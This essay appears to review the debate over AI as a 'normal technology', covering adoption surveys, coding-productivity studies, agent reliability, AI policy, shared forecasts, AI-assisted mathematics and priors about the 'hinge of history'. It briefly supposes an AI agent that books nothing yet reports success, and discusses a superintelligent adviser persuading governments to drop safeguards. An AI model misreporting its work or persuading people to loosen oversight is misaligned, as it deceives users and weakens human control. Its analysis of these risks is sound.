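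The prediction that adoption will be slow depends partly on whether people follow the prescription to keep limits on AI. Clinical trials are slow because bodies take time to respond to treatment, but many other limits are rules that people chose and could drop. Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulators with helping to keep self-driving cars safe. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. If regulators had not revoked that licence, Cruise might have won. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" external to the systems, and by adding "should be" they concede that people have to maintain those limits.

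The forecast could therefore fail without any breakthrough in AI, if companies and governments stopped insisting on human control. Narayanan said in his lecture that a good outcome is "not guaranteed". He thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe, even if the systems were perfectly aligned with human wishes. So whether to let AI act alone is still an important choice in the normal technology view, but thousands of organisations would make it over many years.

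### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends 200,000 businesses a survey that asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, instead of only in the production of goods and services, and the share jumped to about 18%. Because the question changed, that jump is not evidence that adoption rose. In December 2026 Lichtenberg put the share at about a quarter in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

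A count of businesses that use AI gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. By October 2026, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7%, according to a chart Willison (2026) made for *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

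The survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. Their forecasts were too optimistic in late 2023 but have since become more accurate, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study reported by TechInformed. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were. If firms were suddenly rushing to adopt AI, its use would probably have exceeded their forecasts by more.

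Employees report more AI use than businesses do. In Gallup's August 2026 survey of a random sample of US workers, 16% said they used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A year earlier, the figures were 10%, 23% and 45% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*).

These numbers are consistent with either slow or fairly fast adoption. Daily use will reach half of US employees in 2032 if it keeps growing by six percentage points a year, or in early 2029 if it keeps growing by 60% a year. Use of most technologies grows by a constant proportion at first and slows down later, and two surveys aren't enough to tell when that slowdown will happen.

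Gallup's findings on the effects of AI fit the story of the factory belts better. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI said that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. The consultancy McKinsey found something similar among companies in an online survey in May and June 2026, which drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them more productive, yet in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) the share who saw any contribution to operating profit was unchanged at 37%. People may well overrate their own productivity, and a real gain for one employee can also fail to raise the company's profit.

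Effects on employment are small so far. In a Census supplement that Tabarrok cites, covering November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said that AI had not changed the size of their staff, and the rest were split about evenly between growth and cuts. Lichtenberg's headline compares 208,000 layoffs "blamed on AI" with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. Layoffs blamed on AI may have had other causes. Narayanan said that he and Kapoor examined companies that claimed to have replaced software engineers with AI, and that every one was under financial pressure and had another reason to cut jobs.

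Chatbots have spread much faster than this suggests. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to earlier evidence of fast adoption by pointing out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

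The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Its members cite the suspicion that US officials took the formula for the 2025 tariffs from a chatbot, which the government denies. Whether or not they did, a single session would have been enough to produce the formula. Although hours of use are a good guide to how much labour AI saves, they don't reliably show whether it has influenced an important decision.

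The technology scholar Lee Vinsel finds nothing unusual in how people have adopted AI. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), he says that adoption depends on information spreading and people learning, and that most people wait until a tool is obviously useful. He adds that when managers impose a tool, they are the ones who adopt it. One software company has tested how much a manager's order can speed up adoption.

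### What happened when programmers adopted AI

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The company was about as favourable a setting as one could find, because it paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

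The company reached the target only in the tenth month. Average output rose from 21 to 44 pull requests a month. The order had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then grew as they used it more. Comparing each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months removes whatever affected everyone at once, and the main estimate of the gain from AI is then 1.46-fold. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave smaller gains.

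Some details fit the normal technology view well. The gain from AI was about 44% in newer parts of the codebase but only 12% in parts from before 2022, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI users did not pull measurably further ahead of non-users after each release of a more capable model. Higher output was instead associated with accumulated use, as one would expect if people must learn to work with a technology. But by the last release only 36 developers were working without AI, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of better models.

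The extra code had to go through review, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no sign that quality collapsed. But human attention was the bottleneck, and the company got past it by using less of it, a response that the theory of speed limits leaves out. This is a problem for anyone who expects the slow parts of the process to keep people in control.

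In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) asked how much of the extra code turns into software that anyone receives. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

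| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer with these tools writes 17 times as much code but releases only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain why the gain shrinks with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, a stage produces (a·X⁻³ + (1−a)·H⁻³)^(−1/3), where X is what AI supplies, H is human effort and a is the weight on X. If X and H both start at 1 and have equal weight, doubling X while H stays the same raises output by 21%, and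 increasing X without limit raises it by only 26%.

Even infinitely fast coding therefore changes little as long as people do the later stages. However, the ceiling depends entirely on H, and it rises if AI also takes over reviewing and releasing. The company that He and colleagues studied had already begun to hand reviewing over to AI.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but people haven't spent more total time on new apps, as far as ratings and downloads can show. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use. This omission matters here because AI laboratories write such software to build their next models, and they can use it without having any customers for it.

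### Why capable agents still need checking

Organisations keep people in the process partly because AI agents fail unpredictably. Two agents can both score 70% on an ordinary benchmark but fail in different ways. One may succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can hand over those tasks and keep the others. The other may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so somebody has to check everything it does.

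In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the difference. Two of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, have a public stake in the result. The team ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from one benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another. They scored the models on twelve measures, including whether an agent can handle a reworded request and whether it can detect its own failures.

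One measure of how consistently an agent succeeds or fails is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is its success rate on each task. Over many runs, an agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks would score 1, while an agent with a 70% chance on every task would score 0.16.

Accuracy rose dramatically over the two years, but Narayanan says overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Recent models give more accurate confidence estimates and break fewer rules, but they are not much more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

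The study is better evidence for slow automation in 2026 than for slow automation in general. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available, and two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work. The gap should also close if accuracy on real work keeps climbing, because consistency, one part of reliability, must eventually rise with it. An agent with an average success rate of 99% has too few failures to score below 0.96 for consistency.

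### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project accepts that some institutions will resist AI for as long as they can. But it objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, whereas "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive". A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. General-purpose AI is easy to adopt because users can simply explain the task, as they would to a new assistant.

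This reply works well against the evidence about old statistical tools but less well against the example of electricity. A doctor who checks treatment plans with a chatbot still works in the same hospital, under the same rules, and is responsible for the same patients. Informal use can spread within a year while adaptation, the slow stage, has hardly begun.

But the project says adoption matters most in the AI laboratories, the government and the military, so its case doesn't need the whole economy to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the military, so they offer no competing forecast for it. For government, the project cites a survey in which 51% of public employees used AI daily or several times a week. The project also expects the decisive period to end inside the laboratories before outside adoption matters, so averages for US businesses can't refute its view.

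Narayanan argued in his lecture that self-improvement in a laboratory, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate, and that achieving one would not bring about the others. He thinks AI's economic potential already exists, but that realizing it depends on reliability, regulation and knowledge that professionals have never written down. He therefore sees "no particular capability milestone" that would unlock this potential, and no point in racing to reach one first.

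The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Persuasion can't make a ten-year study of side effects finish sooner, but a sufficiently persuasive adviser might convince a government that it doesn't need the study. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, many of their speed limits are weaker than they look, because they are rules that people could be persuaded to change.

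### Resilience and nonproliferation

If AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, defenses belong where they deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails an employee to trick them into giving up a password. Safeguards in the model that writes the email can't distinguish it from marketing, because the harm depends on the rest of the criminal's plan. Email filters, safer browsers and trained staff work better than those safeguards, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

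Resilience extends this approach to all of society. It includes broad measures such as protecting the free press, and narrower ones such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people on every side can support these measures, because they help whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour open model releases and competition between regulators, but admit that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

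Nonproliferation instead limits who can build or obtain powerful models, through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. It appeals to people who expect superintelligence because a government can watch a handful of companies but not thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to keep getting harsher. They also think it would leave everyone depending on a few models. If thousands of products use the same model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

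Each policy can therefore worsen the outcome the other side fears, and the essay warns that a compromise is unlikely to work. It advises pursuing open releases cautiously for now and getting better at changing course if AI develops differently. This advice is sensible for most of the list but least convincing for open releases, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

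In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary". It may act on harms that people anticipate but that haven't yet occurred. It may restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. It may also bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

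By this standard, Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and export controls on chips modest. Licences for each new model, together with limits on downloadable models and on paid access to closed ones, would be far more extreme. They worry that a government which starts with the mild measures will keep adding others as AI improves, so they ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. That is a fair request, but the first mark counts precaution against a policy, and supporters of early intervention can reply that if some harm from AI would be irreversible, waiting for it to occur would defeat the policy's purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that precaution is sometimes right, but their test makes it harder to justify. How much harder it should be depends on whether AI could cause irreversible harm.

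Their most important concession, in the same essay, is that their argument about misuse can't rely on slow adoption as their argument about jobs does, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company, retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. For misuse they rely instead on the balance between offence and defence. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and that anyone could download them, but that defenders gained the most because they have better access to their own systems. They don't claim that this went smoothly. For a time in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

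Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory expects slow change from the schools, hospitals and power grids that would have to defend themselves today. Restricting the best models would gain a few months, but a hospital that needs years to replace its old software can't do much with that time unless it has already started. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the US government, which would have to pay for and coordinate much of this work, has been bad at both.

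## What both camps accept, and how their shared forecasts have fared

People who disagree completely about the 2030s expect much the same of the 2020s, perhaps because research could speed up inside a few laboratories for years while the rest of the economy changed slowly. At a workshop in July 2025, some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* and their critics spent two days looking for a near-term question on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, didn't find one. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the two groups together to write a joint statement, which Asterisk published on 12 November 2025.

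### Normal until strong AGI

Both groups accept that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI. They reason that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically, because if AI automates one part, some other part will hold up the work.

Strong AGI would remove the protection people get from moving to new tasks, because by definition it would be better than they are at making that move too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore agree that if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, things will not be normal at all. They write in Asterisk that their view would then have "failed and/or is no longer useful".

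This concession is smaller than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from the definition of strong AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor still don't expect strong AGI soon.

The forecasters add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives, especially if it spends a long time matching top people at most jobs but not all. So even on the shared view, there may be no particular day when decisions about AI stop being ordinary.

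### Whether a laboratory could build it

The two groups disagree about how to reach strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on a system's environment as well as on the system itself, so a company can't produce it just by training larger language models. The system would have to learn from the real world, as self-driving cars had to learn from driving, and this would limit how fast it learned. Strong AGI might then arrive so gradually that their framework would stay useful in the meantime, although they consider strong AGI itself too distant to plan for.

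The forecasters expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and they think strong AGI is more likely than not to arrive within a decade. The AI Futures Project calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. It expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

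In his July 2026 lecture, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan exempted this kind of discontinuity from his framework, though he doubted that self-improvement would automatically lead to superintelligence. He can hold both views because "recursive self-improvement" covers very different things. A language model might suggest many small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep whatever worked. Narayanan calls that "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning automated trial and error with a system's settings, which researchers have done for years. Or AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into improving it. Presumably only something close to that would qualify for his exemption. A company that announced recursive self-improvement could mean either, so the two camps might disagree about whether the exemption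 applied.

The dispute is therefore partly about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. Both groups accept that if it does, decisions about it won't be ordinary. But somebody has to decide to automate AI research before strong AGI exists, when both groups would still call AI normal. If the forecasters are right, a company could take the most important step while it still looked like routine engineering.

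Some of the disagreement would remain even if strong AGI arrived tomorrow. Everyone who wrote the statement agrees that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage AI's effects, but the forecasters expect those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. This matters for James's tests because a decision can be abnormal without being momentous. If people could still restrain a badly aligned system, they could correct the decision to build it, however much was at stake.

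### New mathematics, two years early

The two groups also expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things and AI systems unable to "independently discover new science". The forecasters agreed "only barely", because they thought strong AGI in 2027 was plausible, though sooner than they expected.

Less than a year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, the company arranged the manuscripts in 372 groups, and by its own account it had set the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group deals with one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the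 results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product that anyone can buy.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. Mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years to prove this conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking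 programs accept the proof.

Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* (Howlett) had reported that Claude couldn't prove it. Just before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus still put a proof at about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date.

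Whether the shared forecast has failed depends on the meaning of "independently" and "science", which the two groups didn't define. The Riemann proof is the greater discovery, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, it seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the work. The October results are a better test of independence. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, but a doctoral student who solves a problem suggested by a supervisor has still made a discovery. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years early. If the two groups meant only experimental sciences, these results don't settle whether it failed.

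Both groups thought such discoveries unlikely by 2029, but the forecasters had put more weight on fast progress, so the early breakthrough counts slightly in their favour.

It is much weaker evidence about whether strong AGI needs slow feedback from the world. A computer can check a Lean proof without any real-world experiment, so a model can detect a wrong step and try again. Learning whether a new drug is safe can take years, however good the model is at mathematics. Narayanan had said in July that AI was much better at tasks with checkable answers, and he expected this to continue.

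His claims about creativity have fared worse. He said in the same lecture that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect seemingly unrelated problems. He suggested that people build their ideas from a small number of reusable elements and can rework them while they think about a problem, even overnight, whereas today's models can't. He presented these as hypotheses that still needed testing.

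Four months later, Alpöge described what looks a lot like such a connection. His proof derives from the mathematician Stepanov's argument about a related problem, which relies on a property called multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where a substitute might exist, and he and Claude tried to build one from chains of "theta lifts", a tool from another part of number theory. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected the suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". This is hard to reconcile with "nowhere close", although it doesn't show that Claude would have found the connection alone, because Alpöge, an expert, chose the direction.

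Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Narayanan partly agrees, saying that near-term self-improvement might greatly increase the speed and efficiency of AI systems, which are easy to measure. They differ over how far a company can get by improving what it can measure. If AI research also depends on judgment that nobody can score automatically, skill at proofs may not carry over to research. The evidence on research judgment is mixed so far.

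De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code don't. This is a serious point about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't make the theorem less true or the system that helped prove it less capable. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

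That delay fits the normal technology view, but further research doesn't always have to wait for people to catch up. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from a result OpenAI published on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November, less than six weeks.

### Mistakes on easy questions

The two groups also expected AI to keep failing at things that people find simple. None of them would be very surprised if, even at the end of 2029, an AI system couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't accidentally book a flight to London. An AI system might get lost on the website, book nothing and then report that it had succeeded.

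Perfect flight bookings by AI in 2029 wouldn't refute this forecast, because the groups said only that failure wouldn't surprise them. They did expect AI to do well on average while sometimes behaving far worse than any person would.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this pattern with 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, such as the same task with different objects. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly four times, giving 16 correct answers in a row.

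The table shows results for some of the 18 models. The last column is each model's single-try score raised to the 16th power, which is how often it would pass if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | All 16 correct if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
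| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models do better than the last column because their errors are concentrated in certain questions, which they get wrong nearly every time. Users often can't tell in advance which questions those are, because they look just like the ones the model can answer. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models had almost no trouble with the other three.

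The results match the forecast, with some qualifications. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Their questions also involve no websites or tools, so they don't test tasks like booking a flight. Rabanser and colleagues used airline tasks, which are closer to that, and found that the newest agents were not much more consistent than older ones.

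The exam also doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Human volunteers answered the original question from each family and got 90.8% right, typically in about a minute, whereas the top five models got between 96% and 98% of all the questions right on a single try. The volunteers didn't have to give 16 correct answers in a row. People and models differ more clearly in which questions they find hard. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and found it easy to count objects or read text in pictures, which models often fail to do.

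Since both groups predicted that such mistakes would persist, the exam results aren't yet evidence for either over the other. But the forecasters think AI developers will plausibly fix the mistakes within five years of the statement and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. If the large gains between closely related models in the table continue, the forecasters will look right about this. Vision may be the hardest part to fix. Errors in visual perception caused about 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only three on vision.

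A model that miscounts coffee mugs falls short of strong AGI, which must be at least as reliable as the best people. It could still be very good at AI research, which is mostly text, code and numbers. If such mistakes persist, they are therefore better evidence that strong AGI won't arrive early than that AI research won't speed up in a way that might lead to it.

### The measurements they promised

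The two groups ended their statement by saying they were working together on metrics to show in advance which of their two futures was approaching. They don't seem to have published any as of December 2026.

Such metrics are hard to design because the two futures look so similar until shortly before strong AGI. Ordinary benchmarks won't work, since both groups think AI could outscore human experts on all the main existing ones by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor would learn little from that, because they think high scores are weak evidence of how easily AI can automate the real work. The forecasters also see a gap between scores and usefulness, but a smaller one, and they treat some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development.

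A project that Narayanan described in his lecture might come closer. His team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem from a paper that researchers have written but not yet made public, so the agents can't find the answer online. The researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, judge the agents' work. The problems are fairly open-ended and require judgment. If the agents did well, it would be harder to maintain that AI is good only at what a computer can check. But machine-learning experiments run on the laboratory's own computers and give results within hours or days, so even excellent work wouldn't show that AI could learn medicine or management without the slow feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor think it needs.

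## How likely it is that the present holds a uniquely important choice

Nobody can yet measure which of these two futures is coming, but we can judge more crudely whether the present holds a choice that will come only once. We can set aside the evidence about AI and ask how likely any given generation is to face the most important choice in history. That likelihood is a prior probability, the credence a person starts from before looking at the evidence. The lower it is, the stronger the evidence about AI has to be to justify believing that our generation faces that choice.

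The philosopher Derek Parfit thought his own generation lived at such a time, writing in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors, and that if they survived the next few centuries, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. He asserted the hinge claim in his books without arguing for it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), tried to make the claim precise enough to assess and concluded that it is probably false.

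### What would make a time the hinge

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it in a fund or in recruiting more altruists. He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should give now or later. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the distant future needs a special reason to spend it today, such as living at the most influential time ever.

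MacAskill's definition of an influential time depends on what people know as well as what they could affect. If a hunter-gatherer had a chance to shape the whole human future but no way of finding out, MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential.

James's test of uniqueness is much easier to pass. Nansen's invitation was unique because he would probably never repeat it, and it didn't have to be the most important invitation in history. So even if MacAskill is right that we don't live at the hinge of history, some decision about AI could still be momentous.

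### The case for a very low prior

MacAskill assesses the claim that people alive today are among the million or so most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to have an astronomical number of people. He takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, which says that before looking at the evidence you should treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever exist. If m people out of n have some property, your prior probability of having it is m/n. For example, if you live in Scotland, your prior for being one of the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

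If people settle just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and the prior probability of being among the top million is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, that probability is one in 100 million.

A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. MacAskill puts the Bayes factor of a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance at around 3, and notes that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. MacAskill thought the case for a coming superintelligence could not be anywhere near that strong, because it consisted of informal arguments without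 data. The measurements of AI research that appeared in 2026 are the kind of data he found missing, but nobody could claim that they have a Bayes factor of 10 million.

He also finds the conclusion "fishy". If you deal a pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if you conclude that you live at the most important time ever, a mistake in your reasoning is a more likely explanation. People have made this mistake before. Over 2,000 years ago Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in China, urged him to conquer the rival states because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

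In an earlier online essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), he put a number on this suspicion. Suppose that people living in the most influential century would certainly see apparent evidence of it, and that people in one in a hundred other centuries would see such evidence too. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. He thought one in a hundred was generous to the claim that ours is the most influential century, since people who lived through the Reformation or the world wars might also have thought they had good evidence. His own credence in the claim was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

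### A prior that favours early times

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in a comment on the 2019 essay that MacAskill's argument depends mostly on the prior, and that he had chosen the wrong one. Extinction, or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen in a given century only if it hasn't happened already, so its probability should be lower for later centuries.

Ord illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. If you know nothing about how likely an event is in each period, and n periods have passed without it, the rule puts its chance in the next period at 1/(n+2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for the next one. But far more people live in a modern century than in an ancient one, so Ord prefers to count people. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. He prefers a variant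 of the rule, the Jeffreys prior, which halves the chance to about 1 in 40.

The table applies Bayes' rule to each starting point.

| Starting assumption | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Probability after a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a trillion trillion future people | 1 in 10^18 | about 10^17 | 1 in 10^16 |
| Uniform over a hundred trillion future people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 1 in a million |
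| Uniform over 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 222 | 5% |
| Jeffreys prior, counting people | 1 in 40 | 4.3 | 72% |
| Laplace's rule, counting people | 1 in 20 | 2.1 | 84% |

Evidence as strong as one ordinary medical trial is enough to raise the probability above 10% under the last of these priors, but no realistic amount of evidence is enough under the first.

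The first three rows give the chance of being among the most influential people or in the most influential century, while Ord's figures give the chance that a pivotal event happens in the coming century. MacAskill pointed out this difference and raised several objections to using Laplace's rule. If the first person ever had used it, they would have given themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if they expected billions of successors. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans or from the industrial revolution. Finally, the probabilities don't add up to 1, because if only three people ever live, the rule gives a total chance of ¾ that one of them is the most influential, although one of them must be.

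Ord answered that he wouldn't use Laplace's rule for properties like strength, only where the length of the future is very uncertain or where an early event rules out later ones. That is reasonable, and it fits extinction and lock-in. A harder problem is that the rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event. Ord accepts that this counts against his prior.

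Someone unsure which approach is right will reach an estimate in between. Suppose that, before considering any history, they gave Laplace's rule (counting people) a 10% chance of being the right approach, and otherwise thought the event next to impossible in any period. The rule gives only about a 1 in 20 chance of a past as long as ours without the event, so their confidence in it falls from 10% to about 0.5%. Their probability of the event in the coming century is then roughly 1 in 4,000. Raising that to 10% would take a Bayes factor of more than 400, which is a large factor for arguments about AI to supply, but far less than 10 million.

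### Whether the low prior assumes survival

Ord also thought that MacAskill's argument proved too much. It seems to imply that extinction in the next century is almost impossible, but only because it assumes that a vast number of people will come after us.

*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) develops this objection. Parfit called the present the hinge partly because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim includes the survival of humanity. If we learned that MacAskill's version was true, we would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction, because we would know it wasn't going to happen soon.

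Mogensen suggests assuming that the expected size of the future population is astronomical, rather than that the population *will* be astronomical. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions, including the present generation. The prior for being among the top million is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion, even though the expected population is still enormous.

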